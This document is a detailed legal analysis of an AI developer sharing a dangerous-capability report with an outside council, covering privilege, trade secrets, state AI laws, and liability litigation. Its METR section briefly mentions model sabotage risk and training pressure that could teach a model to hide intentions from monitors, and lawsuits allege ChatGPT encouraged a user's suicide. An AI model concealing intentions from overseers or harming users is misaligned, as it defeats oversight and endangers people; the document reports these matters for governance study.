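| Contracted evaluator | Survives if the evaluator is helping the lawyer to advise; probably waived if it is giving its own verdict. Undecided for AI evaluators | Probably survives, unless the evaluator may publish the memo or pass it to an adversary. Undecided |
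| Government institute | Waived in most federal courts | Depends on whether the institute could take action against the developer or pass the memo to an agency that could. Undecided |

The trustee is the hardest recipient to classify. Courts generally let a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary share legal advice without waiving privilege, and a trustee who can replace most of the board has some of a parent's power. But shareholders are not normally clients of the company's lawyers, even when they elect its directors. The developer could avoid the question by giving the pages to the directors the trustee has chosen and letting the trustee ask them whether they are satisfied.

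A government institute that only tests models and gives advice resembles the audit agency in MIT's case less than a regulator does. Its staff may still have to share what they learn with other parts of government, so the developer should find out whether they do before sending anything. If the institute is British, the developer also could not rely on Rule 502(a), which covers only US federal agencies.

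### Sending the results without the advice

The developer can avoid nearly all of these problems with the safety team's report by removing the last three pages and sending the council the other 27, which were never privileged. Under Stein's reasoning, sending those pages would not waive privilege over the general counsel's advice on the same subject, because disclosing unprivileged material creates no waiver that could extend to that advice.

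Someone still has to read the 27 pages and take out any sentence that repeats the lawyers' advice. The council loses little, because its members can judge how dangerous the model is without knowing what the lawyers think the company must report.

The defense memo is harder to share because the lawyers chose its tests and wrote up the results. The safety team could tell the council that the model gave a usable answer in 9 of 40 attempts, but copying the lawyers' table of results would disclose part of the memo. Separate tests by the safety team, like Target's ordinary investigation, would avoid the problem.

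Eichen and colleagues' warning about summaries applies best to the defense memo. If the developer told the council only about the lawyers' reassuring results and later cited the council's approval in court, a judge could well decide that fairness required disclosing the other results. Giving the council the bad results too would weaken the argument for disclosure and make the members' advice more useful.

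The developer should also be careful not to reveal legal advice in the cover letter, for example by writing "Our lawyers have confirmed that we can release the model on March 1" instead of "Management plans to release the model on March 1."

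## Whether sharing endangers trade secrets

Removing the general counsel's three pages resolves the privilege problem, but the other 27 would still interest a competitor. They describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and they may reveal how the company trained it. The general counsel could therefore object that sending them to the council would destroy trade secrets. This objection has much less legal support than the one about privilege, because companies routinely share trade secrets.

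### Sharing in confidence

In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a trade secret can survive limited disclosures that further its owner's business. A manufacturer, for instance, has to explain a secret process to whoever builds its machines. The company in the case had modified a furnace for recovering metal from scrap and told two other firms about the changes. A contract that binds every reader to confidentiality is an ordinary example of the "reasonable measures" to protect secrecy that the U.S. Code requires.

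Showing outsiders a trade secret in confidence is safer than showing them legal advice, because the secret is worth money as long as competitors don't have it. Showing it to five council members who are forbidden to use or repeat it doesn't reduce that value.

The owner can still lose trade secret protection through carelessness. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner who tells a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If a council member's research assistant reads the report without having signed a confidentiality agreement, a competitor could later argue that the developer had given up its claim.

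A company can also lose trade secret protection by signing a confidentiality agreement and then ignoring its terms. Convolve, a small technology company, showed its disk-drive methods to Compaq and Seagate under agreements that required it to confirm any oral disclosure in writing within 20 days. It failed to do so after some meetings, and in 2013 the Federal Circuit ruled that it had lost protection for what it had revealed in them. An AI developer with a similar clause would have to send a written notice each time its lead tester explained a technique to the council in person. Some judges have also refused to protect information once the recipient's duty of confidentiality expired, so a two-year agreement would be a poor choice for a method the company expects to use for five years.

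Publishing a trade secret ends its secrecy, no matter who publishes it. If a member posted the report online, the developer could sue for damages, but its competitors would still know what they had read. Having members read the report on site prevents some leaks, and the law gives limited protection for what they remember. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, information that an employee memorized can still be a trade secret, though personal skills cannot. A member who also advises a rival developer would be a serious problem under any contract.

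### Which pages could contain secrets

According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), the trade secrets an AI company could claim include model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what doesn't work. For much of a capability assessment, though, a developer would have trouble showing that the information is valuable because it is secret.

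| Part of an assessment | Claim to be a trade secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, including how the company filters data | Strong | A competitor could copy them |
| Computing power used in training | Strong, if unpublished | It helps a competitor work out how much of an improvement came from better methods |
| Unpublished test questions | Strong | They are expensive to write and lose their value once models train on them |
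| Techniques for drawing out abilities | Depends on how original they are | Researchers have published many of them |
| Scores on public tests | Doubtful after release | Anyone who can use the model can repeat the tests |
| Recommendation to delay release | Possible for a short time | It reveals the company's launch plans |
| Conclusion that the model is dangerous | Doubtful | It tells a competitor little about how to build anything |

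Hattingh would not rule out trade secret status for the last row. A company that has achieved some new ability might treat the achievement itself as a secret, because rivals who learned of it would know where to look. That is plausible for an unexpected breakthrough in drug design. It is less plausible for the finding that "the model gives real help" with a biological weapon, since the developer mainly fears how customers, regulators and juries would respond. Reputational harm is real, but avoiding it isn't the kind of value that the legal definition requires.

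Some of the secrets in the report may belong to someone else. If the developer hired a company to write the biological test questions, the contract probably restricts who may see them, and the council's confidentiality agreements would not change that. The developer would have to get the company's permission or remove the questions. The council could still learn what skills the questions tested and how well the model did.

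Granting a request to try the model creates a separate risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary query access to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data or train another model to copy its behavior. Once the developer releases the model, customers can do the same, so giving access to five council members adds little risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

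The best-documented example of a developer sharing such material comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. Two of these reports cover the risk that Claude models might sabotage research or take other harmful actions on their own. This risk differs from the one in the council's report, but the documents contain a similar mix of methods, results and judgments.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a full draft of its pilot sabotage risk report and the redacted version it planned to publish. The two organizations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and at first the team could not share the drafts even with colleagues. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received an unredacted internal critique of the report, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the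 model did not cross one of the company's danger thresholds.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. One was about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions from people monitoring it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might be wrong and revised parts of the report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees separately, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

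Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria:

- what kind of information the company had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

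The company said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It removed technical details about how it filters training data, trains models and changes them between generations, along with the status of some internal research. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance.

To decide whether Claude Opus 4 was far more capable than its predecessor, METR relied partly on Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train it. METR agreed that the estimate should stay out of the public report, but persuaded Anthropic to tell readers that it had shared one. An outside reviewer can therefore use a trade secret to judge a safety claim without publishing the secret. However, METR could not verify the estimate, so its conclusion rested partly on a number that neither it nor its readers had checked.

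METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in the version Anthropic supplied on March 3, 2026. METR counted five redactions in that version. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

METR accepted all five redactions but objected to two of the labels. It said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the fifth redaction protected Anthropic's operational security as well as public safety. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. These objections were minor, but METR could raise them only because it had read the hidden text.

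Privilege was not among the stated grounds in either review. This is what we would expect if companies write safety reports mainly to explain their decisions and keep legal advice elsewhere. But the evidence is limited, because it comes from two reports by one company that had chosen to be reviewed, and lawyers may have kept sensitive material out of the drafts. METR says it did not assess whether the 2026 report should have included everything Anthropic had disclosed in private correspondence.

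The nondisclosure agreement also limited what METR could publish. In 2025, METR published its list of assumptions without Anthropic's answers. Anthropic reviewed both that document and METR's 2026 review before publication, and METR reworded one minor point in the 2026 review that revealed too much about changes in training between two models. Anthropic could also have vetoed the 2026 review entirely. METR accepted this while the process was still a pilot, but wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

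A council should worry much more about a veto than about five marked redactions, because a company could use a veto to suppress an unfavorable verdict and cite trade secrets as the reason. METR published serious criticism under its arrangements with Anthropic. Another review, METR (2026), drew on nonpublic material and concluded that a report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A developer could give its council the same freedom by reserving the right to remove specified secrets from its members' publications, but not the right to block their conclusions.

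### What happens to secrets a government holds

Public-records laws may require a government to release information it holds, so it can't always promise secrecy as simply as a council member can. Whether information stays confidential under those laws depends partly on what the government promised when it received it.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Congress then changed the law to allow more disclosure, and Monsanto sued under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

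The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Revealing data Monsanto submitted while the promise was in force could be a taking, because the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep it secret. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted after the rules changed, because it knew the new rules when it submitted the data. The justices left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation for any taking, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

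Under *Monsanto*, the timing of a promise matters for an AI developer. If a government institute guarantees confidentiality and the developer relies on it, the developer could be entitled to compensation if the institute later decides to publish. The developer's claim will be much weaker if the law already allows publication when it sends the report.

Lower courts have sometimes gone further than *Monsanto*. In 2002, the First Circuit invalidated a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients when doing so could reduce health risks. Hattingh recounts that no official had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from how American law had traditionally treated such information. Hattingh fears that AI developers could gain the same kind of expectation if lawmakers always defer to their claims.

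The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. For decades, many courts required a company to show that disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual stores received from the food-stamp program. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is required.

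*Argus Leader* makes it safer to send a capability assessment to a federal agency. The exemption covers confidential commercial information that isn't a trade secret, so it might protect even the conclusion that the model is dangerous. The developer should still be able to say that it customarily keeps such reports private if it has shown this one to five people under strict agreements. But a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and judges disagree about how that requirement applies to commercial information. A careful developer would ask for a written assurance first and mark the pages it considers confidential.

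### Redaction rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 exempts those assessments and incident reports from California's public-records law.

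When developers publish documents under SB 53, they may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Glassman explains in a law-firm article that they must also keep the redacted content for at least five years. The law doesn't list privilege as a ground for redaction, but developers rarely need it because the law requires summaries of risk assessments, which they can write without mentioning their lawyers' advice.

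Companies found the rules hard to apply at first and were unsure how to protect their trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53 expressly permits redactions for the developer's own trade secrets but not for those of suppliers, like the one that wrote the biological test questions. Many nondisclosure agreements allow disclosures that the law compels, but some of what a developer publishes under SB 53 is discretionary and may fall outside that exception. The developer could argue that other laws require it to redact the supplier's information, though it is unclear how much redaction that would justify.

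Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act exempts trade secrets from publication (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The state agreed to amend the original bill to bring it closer to California's law.

In the EU, a provider of general-purpose AI models cannot withhold a document from the European Commission merely because it contains trade secrets. The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep such information confidential. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice give the Commission's AI Office full versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. If they need to publish summaries, they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The council in the example is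 asking the developer for the same arrangement, in which an overseer can read more than the public can.

The American state laws are weaker on this point. Hattingh objected that the bills, as they stood in September 2025, let a developer remove safety-critical information whenever it could argue that the information was a trade secret. Officials had no clear procedure for testing that claim. California's SB 53 still has no separate process for contesting redactions, although the state's attorney general can sue over violations.

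Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and requiring them to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials dispute a company's claims of secrecy.

A state might then force a company to publish a method that cost it millions of dollars and that competitors could copy the next day, and the company could bring a claim under the Takings Clause. Hattingh would answer this objection by setting the rules now, before developers can reasonably expect different ones. In many cases, though, giving a qualified reviewer confidential access would answer the safety question without destroying the secret, as it did for Anthropic's estimate of computing power.

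### xAI's challenge to California

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, with no exemption for trade secrets. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as the sources of the data and the number of data points. The law applies to models released since 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

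xAI makes two arguments under the Takings Clause. The first is that California is simply appropriating its property. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won on that theory in a trade-secret case. The second is more conventional and requires a court to weigh the economic damage to xAI, the purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh thinks xAI will struggle here too, because a general summary reveals little that a rival could copy. The company could say that it filters its data, for example, without explaining the filter. xAI's best point may be that the law reaches back to models that companies built before it existed.

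On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms instead of identifying its own secrets (PPC Land, 2026). The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them distinctively. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its separate free-speech claim, but he held that this was not enough to block the law.

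The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision by November 28 and that the duty to disclose remained in force. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California argued that xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have to publish.

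Bernal's ruling is preliminary, and it concerns public disclosure required by a state, which threatens a secret far more than letting five people read a report in confidence. His reasoning is still useful to the council, because a general counsel who says that the 27 pages "contain trade secrets" is making the same kind of claim as xAI. Its members can ask which passages the company means, why a competitor would value them, and whether a summary or a supervised reading would protect them.

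### Reporting a suspected violation

An employee who believes the company is breaking the law can sometimes disclose a trade secret without its permission. In 2016, Congress added an immunity to federal trade-secret law so that employers could not "bully whistleblowers" with lawsuits, in words quoted by the law firm Troutman. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal.

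The text of this immunity is wider than its common description as protection for employees who report crimes. "Individual" includes a council member, and a "violation of law" need not be a crime. In 2018, a federal court in Pennsylvania applied the immunity to a manager who had lost her job and sued for discrimination. Her former employer accused her of passing trade secrets to her lawyer. The law firm Winston & Strawn described the ruling as the first to grant the immunity.

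Employers must mention the immunity in employee contracts that govern confidential information, or refer there to a company policy that explains it. If they don't, they cannot recover extra damages or attorney fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, contractors and consultants count as employees here. The developer would be wise to include the notice in its agreements with council members too, whether or not these unpaid members count as consultants.

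The immunity would not let the lead tester send the report to the council against the company's orders, since the members are neither officials nor the tester's lawyers. It would not cover disclosure to a journalist either. Finding a dangerous ability is not in itself evidence that the company broke the law, because it may be free to release the model. The tester would have a better case if the company had told the public that its tests found no serious danger, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

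SB 53 fills part of the remaining gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even when nobody has broken the law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An outside council member who learned of the same danger would not have that protection.

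## Whether written findings raise a company's liability

The general counsel's last objection is about how a jury would react to the report. Most of it is not privileged, and trade secret claims would only limit who can read it. If an attacker uses the model to injure people and they sue, their lawyers will probably get the 27-page report and read parts of it aloud in court. The general counsel may conclude that the company would be safer if nobody had written the report, and that the next best option is for few people to know it exists.

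Most such lawsuits would be for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

### What the report could prove for a plaintiff

The developer would probably argue first that the attacker, not the company, hurt people. Courts tend to accept that defense only if the misuse was unforeseeable, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The nine pages on how closely the test resembles a real attack would make it hard to claim that nobody foresaw the misuse. But that claim is already weak, because AI experts warn publicly about serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the danger themselves. The report adds evidence that the company foresaw this kind of attack with this particular model. Even then, the company may not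 be liable in every state. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

The report could also help prove causation. If the attacker could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the model's help may have made no difference. A plaintiff would answer by citing the team's own conclusion that the model's help was real. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, thinks liability discourages testing in large part because companies fear creating this kind of evidence (Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

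A manufacturer that knows or should know about a danger in its product may also owe people a warning. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 case in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to keeping the drug off the market. The team's recommendation to hold the model back would help a plaintiff argue that the company had a duty not to release it. An ordinary warning would do little in the biological example, because the attacker knows what the model is helping with and the victims may never have used it. The failure-to-warn theory works better when a chatbot harms its own user.

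The report could cost the company most if a plaintiff used it to win punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law that Ramakrishnan quotes, allows them for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Knowing about a substantial risk and disregarding it can qualify. In California, the plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence and connect it to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. Four pages of advice that the chief executive read and rejected might be enough to do this, but a tester's alarmed comment on a draft wouldn't be enough alone.

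### What it could prove for the developer

If the developer had followed the recommendation and added safeguards, its own lawyers might want to read the report to the jury. OpenAI is already using its tests this way in a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it "engaged in thorough testing" before releasing the model, GPT-4o, and that the model passed. OpenAI needs its test records to prove this, and the family needs them to prove its claims that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

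Ramakrishnan looked for a lawsuit in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behavior. He found none, because every developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a company that admitted it couldn't reduce a serious risk and released the model anyway would invite punitive damages.

Failing to test a model can itself be negligent, so a company can't escape liability just by not looking for dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal then uses it to build a computer worm. They consider it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law. Courts also treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Several leading developers have publicly committed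 to testing for dangerous abilities, so a competitor that skipped tests for dangerous biological abilities would have trouble showing reasonable care.

Still, it is harder to sue a company for failing to run a test than for ignoring a test's result. The plaintiff has to persuade a jury that the test would have revealed the danger and that a careful company would then have acted. This usually takes expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan points out that many people qualified to testify own shares in the developers or have friends or former colleagues there. A company that never tested may lose the case but avoid punitive damages, because the plaintiff can't show that it knew of the danger.

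Ramakrishnan's proposed rule would make such cases easier to bring. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further proof that the developer was careless. A company would then gain less from having no records. The rule may not cover the biological example, where the model did what its user asked. But one version would include behavior that violates the clear safety expectations of third parties, and most people expect a chatbot not to help with a biological weapon.

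### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A developer's new model has a 2% chance of enabling a serious attack. If the developer has never tested for the danger, the attack would cost it $550 million in damages and legal fees, for an expected cost of $11 million. A written finding would let plaintiffs prove more, raising the cost to $800 million. Testing the model and fixing the problem would together cost $3 million.

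| What the developer does | Chance of an attack | Cost of an attack | Testing and fix | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 2% | $550m | None | $11m |
| Finds the danger and does nothing | 2% | $800m | Test only, not counted | $16m |
| Tests and makes a modest fix | 1.2% | $800m | $3m | $12.6m |
| Tests and makes a good fix | 0.5% | $800m | $3m | $7m |

Testing saves the company money only if $3 million plus the remaining expected damages is less than $11 million. The remaining expected damages must therefore be below $8 million, so the fix has to bring the chance of an attack below 1%. The modest fix in the table would prevent two out of every five attacks, but the company would pay $1.6 million more than if it had not tested.

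If the finding did not increase the damages, the break-even point would be about 1.45%. A developer that expects to end up between 1% and 1.45% would avoid the test only because the document could increase the damages in court.

Once the finding exists, though, ignoring it is the worst choice in the table. A self-interested company might therefore have a reason not to write the report, but a strong reason to act on it once it's written.

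The model assumes that the test will find a danger, but a clean result might help the company in court. It also assumes that a company that fixed the problem would pay as much after an attack as one that did nothing. But a jury might decide that the company had taken reasonable care and owed nothing. If that possibility lowered the average cost to $400 million, the break-even point would be 2%, and even a slight improvement would pay for itself.

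The biggest omission is harm that the company never pays for. An attack could kill so many people that compensating their families would bankrupt any developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets, choosing between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. If the company must pay however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law it has some reason, because a jury might decide that a company that chose the safer release wasn't at fault.

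The table also leaves out the council. A plaintiff can demand the report from the developer whether or not the council has a copy, so sharing it would not add much to the $800 million. A jury might be harsher on managers who overruled five outside advisers, but the council might also persuade the managers to act. If the council had a one-in-ten chance of persuading managers who would otherwise do nothing to make the good fix, sharing the report would reduce the expected cost by about $900,000.

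Legislatures could change these figures by increasing the liability of developers that don't investigate risks. Ramakrishnan suggests damages beyond compensation for a developer that injures someone without having hired credible independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable. In the example, an extra $150 million in damages for having no outside testing would raise the expected cost of never testing to $14 million. The break-even point would rise from 1% to just under 1.4%.

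Ramakrishnan doubts such penalties would be enough. In other dangerous industries, regulators can require companies to test and report, which offsets some of the fear of lawsuits. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks highly dangerous abilities are emerging, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check their work.

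### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police. The attacker opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

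Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and the government of British Columbia is also suing. On September 2, students, teachers, a principal and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI's staff concluded. They allege that company investigators decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that some members of the safety team did urge OpenAI to alert the authorities. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane and responsible for public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this allegation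 "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but lacks firsthand knowledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon, who oversees both the investigators and the legal department, also denied that public relations or politics had played any part. The denials Bond quotes don't address whether anyone recommended calling the police.

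These cases partly support the general counsel. If nobody at OpenAI had reviewed the account, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that the company should have been watching, which is a weaker claim than that it knew and did nothing. But much of what they allege had reached the press within weeks of the shooting, so withholding a finding from outside overseers is a poor way to keep it from plaintiffs. The finding also hurts OpenAI mainly because the company did not act as some of its staff advised. A capability assessment would usually be less damaging, because it describes what a model could do for some unknown person, while OpenAI's investigators were looking at one user's conversations.

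Other plaintiffs have used what they could learn about OpenAI's internal disputes. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites the board's brief firing of Altman and a former executive's criticism of him. In another case that Ramakrishnan cites, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". This allegation might make members of an outside council worry that seeing the developer's report would expose them to liability too. They could protect themselves by refusing to endorse a release they consider dangerous, but they would need to read the report to judge whether it is.

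### The state attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit also names Altman, and accuses both of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failing to warn users of its dangers. The numbered paragraphs of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) open with "Not so", footnoted to OpenAI's own page on parental controls. Florida is separately conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. Tech Policy Press reports that eight more attorneys general sued in October, also alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

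Claims like these depend on a difference between what a company tells the public and what is true, and an internal finding can show that the company knew about that difference. An attorney general can often demand documents before suing, as Massachusetts did when it investigated Facebook.

The developer in the example would therefore create more legal risk by announcing that its model "poses no serious biological risk" than by sending 27 pages to its council. A council that had read the report could object to the announcement before the company published it.

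### Subpoenas to outside evaluators

A plaintiff can also seek evidence from outside evaluators who tested the model. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer in the case can issue a subpoena without first asking a judge. The lawyer must notify the other parties before serving a subpoena for documents, so the developer would have a chance to object. The evaluator can object too, and a judge who overrules the objection must protect the evaluator from significant expense.

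Rule 45 gives some protection to experts whom neither side has hired. A judge may cancel a subpoena for an expert's opinion if the opinion doesn't describe specific events in dispute and comes from a study that no party requested. A university researcher who tested the model independently could use this provision. A contracted evaluator probably couldn't, because the developer, now the defendant, asked for the study. A judge may also cancel a subpoena that would reveal trade secrets, or enforce it with conditions if the plaintiff shows a substantial need and will reasonably compensate the recipient.

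If the evaluator has published a review, as METR did for Anthropic's risk reports, the plaintiff can read it without a subpoena. The plaintiff would use the subpoena to seek unpublished material, such as drafts, notes of calls with the developer and findings that the developer had removed.

The threat of subpoenas may also affect which independent testers developers invite to test their models. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models. A developer's lawyers might prefer a tester that keeps few notes. The developer could partly avoid this problem by agreeing in its contract to pay the tester's legal costs if someone subpoenas the tester.

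Plaintiffs have a harder time getting evidence from government testers. A US subpoena has no direct force in Britain, so a plaintiff who wanted records from the UK's AI Security Institute would normally need help from British authorities. US agencies have their own rules about when staff may give evidence in private lawsuits.

### Protective orders and sealing

If a judge issued a protective order for the report, the developer would typically mark the pages it considers confidential. For the most sensitive pages, the order might limit readers to outside lawyers and the experts they hire.

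Judges often prefer disclosure with safeguards to letting a company withhold material. In the copyright litigation in New York, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. She was satisfied that removing identifying details and a protective order would protect users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). An article in the National Law Review advises AI companies to expect such safeguards "rather than wholesale withholding".

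The protection weakens when someone files the document in court, because the public has a traditional right to see court records. A company needs only good cause for a protective order during discovery, but in the Ninth Circuit it must usually give compelling reasons to seal a filing that bears on the merits of a case.

OpenAI has had trouble keeping filings secret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Judge Wang refused to seal parts of filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". People outside a case can also ask for access. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case in Georgia, a New York University law clinic that was not a party asked the judge to open sealed records. Neither side objected, and the judge granted the request after finding no evidence that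 harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest (*Order Unsealing Records*, 2025).

In a more detailed ruling in the Tumbler Ridge litigation on December 3, 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI and Altman keep the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. She found that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

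OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley also rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a troubled minor was a central issue in the lawsuits. She agreed to withhold "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. She set December 8 for releasing the rest and gave the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing the weapons material.

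Corley's ruling concerned chat logs, but her distinction would also suit the developer's safety report. A judge who followed it would probably seal the transcripts showing how to carry out the biological task but leave the recommendation to delay release public. This would protect people from attackers, but the recommendation could still embarrass the developer. The general counsel should therefore not tell management that a protective order will keep the report's most damaging statements private forever, especially if the case goes to trial.

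### Repairs after an incident

After an attack, the developer would want to improve its safeguards immediately. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a plaintiff from using such an improvement to prove that the developer was negligent, that its product was defective or that it should have given a warning. Without this rule, a developer might delay improvements because they would look like an admission of fault.

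The rule keeps evidence of a repair from the jury but does not stop the plaintiff from getting it in discovery. A judge may also admit that evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. If the lead tester testified that no filter could have stopped the attacker, the plaintiff could ask about the filter that the company installed a week later.

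To be excluded as evidence of negligence, the repair must also come after the injury that the lawsuit is about. Suppose one attack happens in June, the developer adds a filter in July, and a second attack happens in August. The June victims can't use the new filter to prove negligence, but the August victims can use it to argue that the developer knew about the problem and didn't do enough.

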